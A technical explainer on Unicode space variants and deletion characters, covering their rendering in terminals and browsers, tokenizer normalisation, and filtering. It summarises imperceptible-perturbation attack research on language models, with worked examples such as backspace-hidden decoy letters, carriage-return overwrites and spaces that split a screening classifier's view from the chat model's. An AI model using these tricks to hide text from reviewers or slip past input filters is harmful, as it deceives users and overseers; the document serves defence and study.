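# Unusual spaces and deletion characters in text given to language models: what they do to parsing and display, and how to filter them

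## The characters, and how a model's input can differ from the text on screen

Unicode is the international standard that gives a number to every character computers exchange, including letters, punctuation, emoji, more than a dozen kinds of space, and a set of control characters inherited from teleprinters. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains it, published version 18.0 of *The Unicode® Standard* in September 2026. A language model works from these numbers, not from how the text looks on screen. The two usually agree, but certain spaces and control characters can cause the user to see one text while the model receives another.

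Suppose a word processor has put a no-break space between "500" and "euros" in the sentence "Pay 500 euros by Friday" to keep the two on the same line. The sentence looks the same as before because a no-break space is as wide as a regular space, as CMOS Shop Talk's *Navigating Spaces in Manuscripts and Beyond* (2021) explains. With formatting marks turned on, the no-break space appears as a small circle and the regular space as a dot. A program that searches for the exact string "500 euros", typed with the space bar, finds no match.

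Unlike the no-break space, a backspace can hide a letter from the reader. The word "transfer" could be stored with a decoy x and a backspace inside it, as t, r, a, n, s, x, backspace, f, e, r. On a display that carries out the backspace, the f overwrites the x and a person reads "transfer". The model still receives the x and the backspace unless an earlier program removes them.

### From code point to token

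Unicode gives each character a number called a code point, usually written as "U+" followed by a hexadecimal number. The ordinary space is U+0020, the no-break space is U+00A0, and backspace is U+0008. Files and network messages hold bytes, and UTF-8 is the usual rule for turning code points into bytes. In UTF-8, the ordinary space and backspace take one byte each (20 and 08 in hexadecimal), while the no-break space takes two (C2 A0). This is why the sentence about the 500 euros grew by a byte when its space changed.

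Software renders text by looking up glyphs, the shapes that a font supplies for characters, and placing them on the screen. Rendering loses information because several code points can produce the same blank gap, and a control character may produce no glyph, a placeholder box or a cursor movement, depending on the program.

A language model receives text as numbers, with no font or screen involved. A tokenizer cuts the text into pieces called tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) describes this as an indexing stage, which converts a sentence into a numerical vector. Because display and tokenization are separate processes, someone can deliberately make the displayed text differ from the text a program processes, a practice called visual spoofing.

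JSON, a format programs commonly use to send text to a model, can represent a backspace as an escape sequence, a backslash followed by the letter b. The receiving program normally converts this sequence back into the single code point U+0008. If the sending program escapes the text twice, however, the model receives a backslash and a b, two ordinary visible characters that delete nothing when displayed. A developer reading a log needs to know whether it contains the backspace character or those two visible characters.

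### The 25 white-space characters

Unicode's data files record the properties of each character. One property, White_Space, marks the spaces, separators and control characters that programming languages should treat as white space when they parse text, according to the annex on the character database from the Unicode Consortium (2026). It covers 25 code points. In the table, an em is the nominal font size, or 12 points in 12-point type, and an en is half an em.

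| Group | Code point | Name | Normal use or width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary space | U+0020 | space | separates words |
| Space variant | U+00A0 | no-break space | keeps two words, or a number and its unit, on one line |
| Space variant | U+1680 | Ogham space mark | separates words in Ogham, an early Irish script |
| Space variant | U+2000 | en quad | one en; equivalent to U+2002 |
| Space variant | U+2001 | em quad | one em; equivalent to U+2003 |
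| Space variant | U+2002 | en space | one en |
| Space variant | U+2003 | em space | one em |
| Space variant | U+2004 | three-per-em space | a third of an em |
| Space variant | U+2005 | four-per-em space | a quarter of an em |
| Space variant | U+2006 | six-per-em space | a sixth of an em |
| Space variant | U+2007 | figure space | the width of a digit, for columns of numbers |
| Space variant | U+2008 | punctuation space | the width of a full stop |
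| Space variant | U+2009 | thin space | about a fifth of an em; groups digits in measurements |
| Space variant | U+200A | hair space | thinner than a thin space; sometimes surrounds a dash |
| Space variant | U+202F | narrow no-break space | French punctuation, digit grouping, Mongolian |
| Space variant | U+205F | medium mathematical space | four eighteenths of an em, in formulae |
| Space variant | U+3000 | ideographic space | the width of one Chinese or Japanese character |
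| Tab or line character | U+0009 | tab | moves to the next tab stop |
| Tab or line character | U+000A | line feed | ends a line |
| Tab or line character | U+000B | line tabulation | moves down to a vertical tab stop |
| Tab or line character | U+000C | form feed | ends a page |
| Tab or line character | U+000D | carriage return | ends a line, often together with U+000A |
| Tab or line character | U+0085 | next line | ends a line in some text from IBM mainframes |
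| Tab or line character | U+2028 | line separator | ends a line |
| Tab or line character | U+2029 | paragraph separator | ends a paragraph |

Most of the space variants come from manual typesetting, in which compositors filled out lines with fixed-width pieces of metal. In its guidance for font designers, Microsoft notes that most computers support only two kinds of space in digital fonts, the ordinary space and the no-break space, and that page-layout programs have their own controls for word spacing. It recommends making the ordinary space about a quarter of an em wide in a font of average width, and at least a fifth of an em. In a font that follows this guidance, readers are unlikely to be able to tell a four-per-em space from an ordinary one.

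Some of the variants are everyday characters in other languages. French typography puts a narrow space before tall punctuation marks such as the question mark, and this space is non-breaking so that the mark can't land alone at the start of a line. A proposal to the Unicode Consortium to revise its line-breaking rules names U+202F as the preferred character for this "espace fine insécable" and for grouping digits. The ideographic space fills the same square cell as a Chinese or Japanese character, and Japanese input software commonly produces it when the user presses the space bar. A filter that treats every space variant as an attack will therefore flag ordinary French and Japanese messages.

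A character's name doesn't reliably show whether it has the property. The zero-width space, U+200B, lacks it despite its name. Unicode originally classified U+200B as a space but later moved it to the format characters because it is used to mark where a line may break, as the Unicode Consortium explains in the same annex. Appearance is also unreliable. The Hangul filler, U+3164, looks blank but counts as a letter, while the Ogham space mark has the property but appears as a line in many fonts.

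Two independent lists support the table. Apache OpenNLP's *Class UnicodeWhitespace*, part of an open-source language-processing library, also has 25 code points, and separately lists six that people often mistake for white space, including the zero-width characters. The table's ranges also match those in Cryspen's *perl_space.rs*, a source file generated from Unicode 16.0 data, which is two versions behind the current standard. Each release's own data file, PropList.txt, is authoritative, so a developer should generate a filter's list from the 18.0 file instead of copying it from a table.

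Copied lists go wrong in several ways:

- Age. The Unicode Consortium's *PropList-6.0.0.txt* (2010) has 26 code points, because it still includes the Mongolian vowel separator, U+180E, which lost the property in version 6.3. Documentation for the Scheme language, *char-set:whitespace*, gives 24 for Unicode 3.0, with the zero-width space among them.
- Partial charts. The Unicode Consortium's chart *Separator Space* (2025) shows 16 spaces and omits the Ogham space mark.
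- Built-in tests with promising names. Java has two, and Apache OpenNLP avoids both. `Character.isWhitespace` misses the no-break spaces and accepts four control characters that lack the property, U+001C to U+001F. `Character.isSpaceChar` misses tabs and line breaks.
- A similar property. Unicode also defines Pattern_White_Space, which leaves out U+2000 to U+200A and includes two invisible text-direction marks, as Leonard (2016), in *Re: Whitespace characters in Unicode*, pointed out on the standard's mailing list.

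### Backspace, delete and carriage return

Control characters stand for actions. Unicode inherited 65 of them from older character sets and put them in their own category, Cc. Aivosto's *Control characters in ASCII and Unicode* lists text layout, transmission and device control among the uses of the oldest group. Three of the 65, backspace (U+0008), delete (U+007F) and carriage return (U+000D), are the deletion characters, which can hide neighbouring text on some displays.

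These characters behave oddly because they come from teleprinters and punched tape. Backspace moved a teleprinter's printing position one place to the left without erasing anything, so an operator could use it to underline a letter or print an accent over one. Carriage return moved the printing position back to the start of the line, and a separate character, line feed, advanced the paper. Windows text files still end each line with both. Delete comes from punched tape, as UnicodeFYI's *Control Character* notes. An operator who punched a wrong character could not fill in the holes but could punch all the remaining ones, and the reading machine skipped any row with every hole punched. Seven holes represent seven binary ones, so delete's code is 127, or 7F in hexadecimal.

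Of backspace, delete and carriage return, only carriage return is also in the White_Space table. Unicode treats it as a line break but prescribes no meaning for the other two, leaving that to other standards and to the software that displays the text. So "transfer" with its decoy letter has no single correct rendering, and a backspace hides a letter in some programs but not in others.

When a user presses Backspace in a chat box, the program removes a letter and normally stores nothing in its place. A backspace character (U+0008) in a message means that a program wrote it there or a person pasted or inserted it.

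### Accidents and attacks

Many of these characters arrive by accident. Web authors use no-break spaces to control line breaks, and a reader who copies a passage may copy them too. A PDF file mainly records which glyphs to place where, so an extraction program has to work out the code points and often the gaps between words, and two programs can return different spaces for the same page. Professionally typeset text contains thin and hair spaces. Control characters also have harmless sources. Traditional Unix manual pages make a letter bold by printing the letter, a backspace and the same letter again, and a saved terminal log may contain a carriage return for every update of a progress bar. A backspace in a terminal log is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, though one in the middle of a word in a chat message is stronger evidence because it has fewer harmless explanations.

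The standard account of deliberate use is that of Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*. They attacked language software, from machine translation to web search, with changes to the encoding of a text that a person cannot see, and they needed no knowledge of the model inside. They named four classes of change:

- Invisible characters. The attacker inserts a code point that produces no visible glyph, such as the zero-width space.
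- Look-alikes, or homoglyphs. The attacker replaces a letter with one of the same shape, for instance a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one.
- Reorderings. Text-direction controls, which exist for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew, make the display show characters in an order other than the stored one.
- Deletions. A control character such as backspace hides a letter that stays in the stored text.

Later researchers adopted the scheme. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applies it to source code, using U+202E for reordering, U+200C for invisible characters and U+0008 for deletion. It wrongly describes U+200C, the zero-width non-joiner, as effectively a space character, but U+200C lacks the White_Space property and does not separate words. It also says that backspace removes characters from the rendered text, but omits that this happens only if the display carries out the backspace.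 *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) uses all four classes against software that checks claims against evidence. It attributes their effect mainly to the tokenizer, which splits the altered words into the wrong pieces or replaces them with an "unknown" token.

An attack of this kind works only if its characters reach the target unchanged. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested this for text messages. Invisible characters and look-alikes passed intact through SMS and its successor RCS, and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. The study limited its imperceptible attacks to those two classes, so it doesn't show whether a backspace would also arrive intact.

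Deletion characters have their own class in this taxonomy, but space variants do not fit neatly into any of the four. A thin space does not belong in the invisible class, since it takes up width and a careful reader may notice the narrower gap. A no-break space (U+00A0) in place of an ordinary one comes close to a look-alike, but that class is mostly about letters, and an em space looks different from the space it replaces. Space variants also do not reorder or hide anything. A filter built class by class from the taxonomy can therefore remove every zero-width character and still pass a no-break space to the model unchanged. An experiment on the four classes may also never have changed a visible space, so its results are no substitute for measuring the effect of changing one.

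## What a person sees in a browser, an editor and a terminal

Readers can tell one space from another only by its width, but the width of an ordinary space varies between fonts and, in justified text, between lines, because software stretches each line to fill the column. Most space variants therefore go unnoticed on any screen. The effect of a deletion character depends much more on the program. A terminal can hide a decoy letter completely, while a browser normally leaves it visible.

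### Spaces that a careful reader can notice

If a chat program sets text at 16 pixels in a font whose ordinary space is a quarter of an em, that space is 4 pixels wide. A no-break space and a four-per-em space are also 4 pixels wide, a medium mathematical space is about 3.6 and a thin space is 3.2. Few people reading for meaning will notice a difference of less than a pixel. The three-per-em space (5.3 pixels) and the six-per-em space (2.7) are slightly easier to see, but a reader would probably attribute the difference to the font. The en space is 8 pixels wide, and the em space and the ideographic space are 16, so anyone who looks at the gaps can spot them. The Ogham space mark is the most obvious in the many fonts that draw it as a line.

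Justifying text can change which unusual spaces are visible. W3C's *CSS Text Module Level 3*, which contains the rules browsers follow when they lay out text, counts the ordinary space and the no-break space as word separators but excludes the fixed-width spaces (U+2000 to U+200A and U+3000). When a browser justifies a line by widening the gaps between words, it widens only the word separators. A no-break space therefore stretches with its neighbours and stays hidden, while an en space keeps its 8 pixels. If the ordinary gaps on that line have grown from 4 pixels to 8, the en space matches them. A four-per-em space on the same line would now look too narrow, although it was indistinguishable before. Browsers may justify text in other ways, so a space in the same paragraph can be hidden in one browser and visible in another.

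A no-break space can be noticeable where a line wraps. In a narrow window, "500 euros" with a no-break space between the words moves to the next line as a unit and leaves a short line above it, which looks like normal uneven wrapping. Several no-break spaces in a row are also noticeable, because a web page normally collapses a run of ordinary spaces into one but displays every no-break space.

Terminals place text on a grid of equal cells. Most space variants, even wide ones such as the em space, take one cell and so look the same as an ordinary space (U+0020). The ideographic space takes two.

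### Backspace, carriage return and delete in a terminal

A terminal emulator, the program behind a command-line window, keeps a cursor in the cell where the next character will go. A backspace moves the cursor one cell to the left and erases nothing. With the decoy x in "transfer", the steps are:

1. The letters t, r, a, n and s fill columns 1 to 5. The x fills column 6, and the cursor moves on to column 7.
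2. The backspace returns the cursor to column 6. The x is still on the screen.
3. The f goes into column 6 and replaces the x, because a cell holds only one letter.
4. The e and the r fill columns 7 and 8, and the reader sees "transfer".

In a terminal, a backspace moves the cursor back without erasing anything, so it hides a character only when later text replaces that character. If the stored text is "trans", an x, a backspace and then "fer", the f replaces the x and the screen shows "transfer". A teleprinter would have printed the f on top of the x and left a smudge. If the stored text is "transfer" followed by an x and a backspace, the screen shows "transferx" until later text covers the x.

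A carriage return works the same way over a longer distance, because it moves the cursor back to column 1. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues give the example of "Hello ", a carriage return and "Goodbye World", which displays as "Goodbye World". The first text fills 6 columns and the second fills 13, so the second covers the first completely. In the opposite order, some of the first text survives:

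| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | G | o | o | d | b | y | e | | W | o | r | l | d |
| After the carriage return | H | e | l | l | o | | | | | | | | |
| On the screen | H | e | l | l | o | y | e | | W | o | r | l | d |

If a program prints "Goodbye World", a carriage return and then "Hello", the terminal shows "Helloye World". The text after a carriage return hides the whole line only if it covers at least as many columns as the text before it. For this reason, programs that draw progress bars often pad a shorter message with spaces to cover the end of a longer one.

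Most terminals ignore the delete character, U+007F, when a program prints it, so it hides nothing. This is true of the Linux console and of most emulators that imitate the VT100, the DEC terminal whose behaviour became a common standard. The x in "transfer" would stay on the screen if a delete followed it instead of a backspace. People confuse the two characters because the Backspace key on many systems sends a delete to the computer. The computer's terminal software then removes the letter from the line being typed and clears it from the screen by printing a backspace, a space that overwrites the letter, and another backspace.

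What a person sees also depends on the program that sends text to the terminal. `cat` passes a file through unchanged, so the terminal acts on each backspace. `less`, which shows a file one screen at a time, processes backspaces itself. By default it shows a letter, a backspace and the same letter as one bold letter, because old manual pages mark bold type that way, and it drops most other backspaces together with the letter before them. A developer who opens a log in `less` will therefore miss the decoy x too.

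### Why browsers leave the decoy letter in view

Browsers lay out characters one after another, with no cursor that moves back over finished text. Browser makers have long argued about whether a stray control character should be visible.

CSS 2.1, an earlier version of the web's style rules, required browsers to render most control characters like any normal character. Esfahbod (2014) pointed out on the working group's mailing list that a draft of CSS Text had reversed this and required browsers to ignore them. James Clark had already objected there that the change conflicted with Unicode, under which a control character that is not white space should appear normally, with a missing-character symbol if the font has no glyph for it. In reply, O'Callahan (2014) said that Firefox hid control characters in ordinary pages but showed them in text inputs, plain text files, developer tools and page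 source. Some of his colleagues at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, wanted them visible everywhere so that people would find and fix the faulty pages.

By the end of 2014 the working group had decided that control characters should be visible. In the wording quoted by jfkthame (2022), the account name of Mozilla developer Jonathan Kew, control characters other than tabs, line feeds, carriage returns and line-break sequences "must be rendered as a visible glyph". If the font's own glyph is invisible, the browser has to make a visible one.

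Browser makers were slow to adopt the rule because none wanted its browser to be the only one showing odd boxes on other people's pages. Firefox 43 contained the change, but its developers switched it off in release builds while they waited for Chrome (jfkthame, *spurious control characters within content should be rendered as hexboxes, not hidden*). According to Chromium's *Render Unicode control characters*, Chrome had been replacing control characters with a space or a zero-width space. That code change stopped this, but only when an experimental switch was on. Eklund (2016), in *Intent to Ship*, proposed turning it on for everyone and wrote that all other browsers had already changed. A colleague replied that he could see the new behaviour only in a pre-release version of Firefox. A year later, Quan (2017), in *[css-text] Control characters* still knew of no browser that was shipping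 the rule.

The browsers have since gone separate ways:

- Firefox. The released version hides stray control characters. Mozilla's *Experimental features in Firefox* lists the visible form as on by default only in Nightly, the daily test build, and off in Developer Edition, Beta and Release. jfkthame (2017) described that form as a box with the character's code inside it in tiny hexadecimal digits. Delete follows the same setting as backspace, according to a comparison of Firefox 51 with Nightly in Mozilla's bug tracker.
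- Chrome and other browsers built on Chromium. Their rendering engine, Blink, hands control characters to the font as if they were printable. The reader may get a box, a blank or some unrelated symbol. Ishii (2022), who works on Blink, confirmed this and said that the engine had not yet implemented the requirement to make invisible glyphs visible.
- Safari. Its engine, WebKit, changed in August and September 2021 to draw control characters visibly, as Maxfield (2015), in *Control characters (Unicode category Cc) should be rendered visibly*, recorded in a report that stayed open for six years. Before the change, the old behaviour accounted for about 60 of the test failures specific to Safari.
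- WebKit on Linux. The versions for Linux desktops and embedded devices failed the same tests, because control characters mostly rendered as nothing there. Goldmints-Orlov (2021), in *[GLIB] imported/w3c/web-platform-tests/css/css-text/white-space/control-chars-*, fail*, reported this the day WebKit's main change went in, and the report was later reopened.

*enable the preference to make stray control characters visible (as hexboxes)* describes tests that jfkthame and a colleague ran on Chrome 62 in late 2017, which showed that Chrome's display of these characters depends on the font. The same test page showed empty boxes on Windows 10 and nothing on macOS. On Linux it showed boxes until jfkthame switched the page to NanumGothic, a font with blank glyphs for these characters. The boxes then vanished, but the blanks still took up room. Chromium's developers later closed their own report without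 a fix and said they were working instead on a fallback that would give every code point a glyph. These results are old, so developers should repeat the test on the browsers their users have now.

None of these versions of the rule required a browser to remove the letter before a backspace. *Bad Characters* gives the example "You are a coward and a fool." stored with five decoy letters, each followed by a backspace. A terminal displays the sentence without the decoys. A browser that only hides the backspaces displays "You akre aq Acoward and a fovJol." One that shows them puts a box after each decoy letter.

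A carriage return does not overwrite text in a browser either. *U+000D must be treated the same as U+0020*, a test by Rivoal in the large collection that browser makers share, passes only if the browser shows a carriage return as an ordinary space. The details are still under discussion. One proposal in the working group would stop classing carriage return and form feed as control characters and add them to CSS's own list of white space. Lilley (2026) suggested keeping the current rules, partly because a change might break existing pages. Under either option, a browser given "Goodbye World", a carriage return and "Hello" would show all the letters.

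When a developer repeats these tests, the browser may alter a control character before layout. Rivoal, in *Control charcters must be visible*, inserted a form feed through a style rule to keep the HTML parser from changing it. If a test page displays nothing, the character may have been lost before layout.

### Whether deletion attacks work on every platform

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues argued that deletion attacks do not depend on the font, because Unicode allows no glyphs for the basic control characters. They also argued that the attacks generally do not depend on the platform, because implementations of deletion vary little. The browser evidence contradicts both claims. NanumGothic has blank glyphs for these characters, and kolan_n, in *C0 and C1 characters are rendered incorrectly*, built a font with visible ones. Firefox draws its own boxes partly because some fonts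 map control characters to unrelated or invisible glyphs, which could mislead the reader. Chrome 62 gave different results on Windows and macOS, and none of the browsers deletes the decoy letter.

In a browser, the attack also fails the paper's own definition of an imperceptible change, which requires that a standards-compliant renderer show no difference or that an average reader not notice the difference. A browser that follows the CSS rule has to show the backspace, and a reader who sees "fovJol" is unlikely to miss the change.

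*Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with the 2021 paper, reached much the same view through a practical test. The researchers copied articles from Simple Wikipedia to their own site and altered the text in seven ways to see whether search engines would still find it. Two of the alterations put an X before a backspace or a delete character. Both produced visible flaws in most web browsers, and the researchers expected attackers to avoid them. This is better evidence than the 2021 paper's general statement about Unicode, because it comes from looking at pages in browsers. It doesn't affect the 2021 measurements of what models do with backspaces, because those experiments sent the characters straight to the models without displaying them.

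The earlier paper notes that most systems do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, which limits the attack. A terminal stores only what is left in each cell, so someone who copies the word "transfer" from it and pastes it into a chat gets the word without the x or the backspace. The decoy therefore usually has to reach the model through a file, a log or a direct request.

The table shows how each display handles an x followed by a backspace or delete character, and a carriage return in the middle of a line.

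| Display | Backspace | Delete | Carriage return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, printing with `cat` | next letter replaces the x | usually ignored; x stays | later text overwrites the line from column 1 |
| `less`, default settings | hides the x | appears as `^?`; x stays | appears as `^M` |
| Firefox, release version | invisible; x stays | invisible; x stays | overwrites nothing |
| Chrome | box, blank or symbol from the font; x stays | same as backspace | overwrites nothing |
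| Safari | visible glyph; x stays | visible glyph; x stays | overwrites nothing |

The deception therefore works on terminals and on programs that imitate them, including some that run in a browser. The terminal panel in Visual Studio Code and many cloud consoles use web technology to display a terminal, and Jupyter notebooks process backspaces and carriage returns in a program's output before displaying it. A developer who reads logs in a web page still has to find out whether the page imitates a terminal.

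On an ordinary chat page, the more likely problem is that the user sees an extra letter, takes it for a typing error, and never learns that the message also contains a control character. This is the reverse of the problem the attack literature describes.

### Making the characters visible

Editors vary in what they show by default. Vim displays a backspace as `^H` and a delete as `^?`. In an old Mozilla discussion, *Hexboxes (e.g. 0003) appear in mIRC script code*, a commenter found that the Mac editor TextWrangler hid control characters until the user chose "show invisibles", which replaced them with upside-down question marks. The script under discussion contained a control character that its author had apparently pasted in, though a visible command would have worked. Firefox showed the character as a box, while Safari showed nothing.

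Visual Studio Code has separate settings for showing deletion characters and unusual spaces. `editor.renderControlCharacters` draws control characters, and `editor.unicodeHighlight.invisibleCharacters` marks characters that have no width or only reserve space, including many unusual spaces. The better-known option that draws white space as dots is meant for ordinary spaces and tabs, so a gap without a dot is worth checking.

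Code hosts offer less help with these characters. GitHub puts a warning above a file that contains text-direction controls, but a file without the warning may still contain a backspace or a thin space. Reviewers who approve changes in a browser will see a decoy letter but won't notice a no-break space.

On the command line, `cat -v` prints a backspace as `^H`, a delete as `^?` and a carriage return as `^M`. In this output, a backspace looks the same as a typed caret and H, and every non-English letter becomes a string of codes, which makes French or Japanese text unreadable. A hexadecimal dump from a tool such as `xxd` distinguishes a backspace from a typed caret and H, because it shows the first as the byte 08 and the second as the bytes 5e and 48.

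For logs, the most convenient method is to print text in escaped form. In Python, `json.dumps(text)` with its default settings writes a backspace as `\b`, a carriage return as `\r`, a delete as `\u007f` and a thin space as `\u2009`. Every deletion character and space variant then appears as visible characters in any terminal or browser. The function also doubles any backslash already in the text, so a real backspace remains distinct from a typed backslash followed by b. The log should record the text just before it goes to the tokenizer, because earlier steps may have changed it.

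## Following the characters through normalisation and tokenization

A tokenizer may replace or remove characters before it splits the text into pieces and looks up a number for each, so what the model receives may differ from the text given to the tokenizer. The tokenizer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns every space variant into an ordinary space and drops every backspace. The GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 tokenizers keep both characters, and none of the three removes a decoy letter.

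### From bytes to token numbers

Text passes through five stages between a file or network message and the model:

1. Decoding. A program turns bytes into code points, and escape sequences into the characters they stand for.
2. Normalisation. The tokenizer may replace some code points with others or delete them.
3. Splitting. A pattern cuts the text into pieces, which are roughly words, numbers, punctuation and runs of white space.
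4. Merging. Within each piece, the tokenizer joins bytes or letters into the longer units that its vocabulary contains.
5. Lookup. The tokenizer replaces each unit, now a token, with its number.

A decoding mistake can change a space before the tokenizer receives it. In Latin-1, an older encoding for Western European languages, a no-break space is the byte A0. A program that reads a Latin-1 file as UTF-8 finds this byte invalid and usually either skips it or replaces it with the replacement character U+FFFD. BERT's cleaning code removes U+FFFD, so "pay now" can reach that model as "paynow" in both cases. In the opposite mistake, a program reads the no-break space's UTF-8 bytes, C2 A0, as two Latin-1 characters, and a stray "Â" appears before the space.

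Most current language models use byte-pair encoding for the merging stage. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes training as starting with every piece cut into single bytes. The program joins the most frequent pair of neighbours in the training text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. On new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the order it learned them. To build " the", for example, it joins the space to the t and the h to the e, then joins the two halves.

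In standard byte-pair encoding, a merge can't cross the boundary between two pieces, so the splitting pattern limits what can become a token. Schmidt and colleagues found that byte-pair encoding and WordPiece, the method BERT uses, turned well over 90% of the pieces into single tokens, in tests on 5 gigabytes of text with vocabularies of about 41,000 to 131,000 tokens. For common words, then, the splitting pattern largely determines the tokens. An unusual space can change the pieces on both sides of it, even if every letter stays the same.

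### How NFKC acts on spaces

For many characters, Unicode's data files list an equivalent character or sequence. Canonical equivalents are two ways of writing the same character. Compatibility equivalents differ in appearance or behaviour, such as width or whether a line may break next to the character. The normalisation form NFC uses only canonical equivalents, and NFKC uses both kinds.

NFC changes only two of the 16 space variants, turning the en quad (U+2000) into the en space and the em quad (U+2001) into the em space. It leaves the no-break, thin and ideographic spaces as they are, so a tokenizer that applies "Unicode normalisation" may still pass all three to the model.

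NFKC turns 15 of the 16 spaces into U+0020, but not the Ogham space mark, which has no canonical or compatibility equivalent. It doesn't shorten runs of spaces, so two no-break spaces become two ordinary ones. It also changes some characters that aren't spaces; for example, a superscript 2 becomes an ordinary 2. Neither form changes control characters such as backspace, delete and carriage return.

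### Three tokenizer designs

BERT's published code cleans the text one character at a time. It replaces tabs, line feeds, carriage returns and everything in Unicode's "space separator" category with an ordinary space. That category contains the ordinary space and its 16 variants, including the Ogham space mark. The code removes the remaining control characters and the invisible format characters. It then splits the text at spaces and punctuation, and cuts each word into the longest pieces it can find in the vocabulary.

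This cleaning can join words. The code treats a form feed (U+000C) as a control character rather than white space, so if only a form feed separates two pages of extracted text, the last word of one page runs into the first word of the next.

SentencePiece, an open-source tokenizer library from Google, lets developers choose a normalisation rule when they train a tokenizer, and stores the rule in the model file. The default, `nmt_nfkc`, applies NFKC with some additions, which turn tabs, line breaks and the Ogham space mark into ordinary spaces and delete most of the old control characters, including backspace and delete. The plain `nfkc` rule lacks these additions and leaves a backspace in place, and the `identity` rule changes nothing.

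Whichever rule applies, SentencePiece then replaces each ordinary space with a visible symbol, U+2581, and treats that symbol as part of the text. Under `identity`, a no-break space isn't replaced and remains a separate character. If the vocabulary lacks that character and the developers enabled byte fallback, the tokenizer represents the character by its bytes. Without byte fallback, it uses an "unknown" token, which doesn't identify the original character.

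Byte-level byte-pair encoding, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-2, starts from the 256 possible bytes, so it can represent any character without an "unknown" token. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 14 tokenizers, reports that those of GPT-2, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 apply no Unicode normalisation, while Qwen 3's applies NFC. It also shows variation within the SentencePiece family, in which the multilingual model XGLM uses NFKC but Phi-3 and Gemma 2 use no Unicode normalisation.

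| Design | No-break, thin and ideographic spaces | Backspace and delete | Carriage return |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-style cleaning | become U+0020 | removed | becomes U+0020 |
| SentencePiece, `nmt_nfkc` | become U+0020 | removed | becomes U+0020 |
| SentencePiece, `identity` | kept | kept | kept |
| Byte-level byte-pair encoding | kept | kept | kept |

A tokenizer may not behave as designed. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, compared 54 tokenizers and found construction defects in three. The defects were an incomplete starting set of bytes and the loss of standalone spaces, both of which the paper describes as common results of tokenizer training. Developers should therefore run the characters through the tokenizer they use. If "pay now" gives the same token numbers with an ordinary space and a no-break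 space, the tokenizer has normalised the difference away. For many open models, the file `tokenizer.json` also lists the normalisation rule and the splitting pattern.

A system may use more than one tokenizer. If a BERT-style classifier screens messages before they go to a chat model with a byte-level tokenizer, the classifier receives an ordinary space where the chat model receives a no-break space. Testing the classifier therefore doesn't show how the chat model handles the character.

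### "Pay now" with four different spaces

The table follows four versions of "pay now", each with a different space between the words. A code point in square brackets stands for the space, and a plus sign separates the pieces.

| Space | UTF-8 bytes | After NFKC | Pieces under GPT-2's pattern | Pieces under GPT-4's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, U+0020 | 20 | U+0020 | pay + [0020]now | pay + [0020]now |
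| No-break, U+00A0 | C2 A0 | U+0020 | pay + [00A0] + now | pay + [00A0]now |
| Thin, U+2009 | E2 80 89 | U+0020 | pay + [2009] + now | pay + [2009]now |
| Ideographic, U+3000 | E3 80 80 | U+0020 | pay + [3000] + now | pay + [3000]now |

BERT-style cleaning and SentencePiece's default rule each make all four versions identical before the splitting stage. The model receives the same tokens each time, so the choice of space can't affect its answer.

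The two OpenAI patterns have different rules for words. GPT-2's rule, ` ?\p{L}+`, matches an optional ordinary space (U+0020) followed by one or more letters. No other space can match, so a no-break space before "now" is matched by a later rule for white space and becomes a separate piece. In GPT-4's pattern, as Schmidt and colleagues explain, the letters may be preceded by any single character except a letter, a digit or a line ending. This includes the ordinary space, all the space variants, tabs, brackets and quotation marks.

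Both outcomes differ from the model's usual input. A vocabulary normally has separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front, and the form with the space is far more common in running English text. Under GPT-2's pattern, the model receives one or more tokens for the no-break space, then "now" without its space, as it would appear at the start of a text. Under GPT-4's pattern, the no-break space and "now" form one piece, which becomes a single token only if the tokenizer learned a merge for that combination. Otherwise, the piece becomes several tokens.

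Neither pattern is clearly better for ordinary text. Schmidt and colleagues cite an experiment in which a pattern that allows only an ordinary space before a word beat GPT-4's with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but showed no significant difference with 80,000. In another experiment, GPT-2's pattern did best on tasks where a model must cope with variation in language, and looser patterns did better on tasks where it must notice that variation. Schmidt and colleagues allow only the ordinary space in their own pattern, which splits "pay now" in the same places as GPT-2's.

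When a run contains an ordinary space and a no-break space, their order can change how the text is split, even though both orders look the same on screen. Both OpenAI patterns separate the last white-space character from the rest of the run so that it can join the next word. If the no-break space comes first, "now" keeps its usual leading space under either pattern. If the ordinary space comes first, GPT-2's pattern leaves "now" with no leading space, while GPT-4's attaches the no-break space to it.

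A developer who prints the tokens may see odd letters in place of the spaces. GPT-2's code maps every byte to a printable character, and Hugging Face's tokenizer library displays tokens in that form. An ordinary space appears as Ġ, a no-break space as Âł, a thin space as âĢī, an ideographic space as ãĢĢ and a backspace as Ĉ. This is the normal display of a byte-level vocabulary, though it can look like a decoding error.

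### Why removing a backspace leaves the decoy letter

*Bad Characters* hid the decoy k in "are" by storing the word as a, k, backspace, r, e, which a terminal shows as "are". The tokenizers produce the following:

- BERT-style cleaning drops the backspace and leaves "akre". The vocabulary is unlikely to contain that word, so the tokenizer will probably cut it into fragments.
- SentencePiece's default rule also produces "akre". Under `identity`, the k and the backspace both remain.
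- GPT-2's pattern gives three pieces, "ak", the backspace and "re". A backspace is not white space in Unicode, so the pattern handles it like a punctuation mark.
- GPT-4's pattern gives two pieces, "ak" and the backspace joined to "re", because its word rule accepts a control character before a word just as it accepts a no-break space.

The model never receives the word "are" from any of them. A program that removes a backspace without carrying out its action leaves the decoy letter behind, and so does a filter that strips control characters before the tokenizer runs. The filter's output matches what the released version of Firefox displays, not what a terminal displays.

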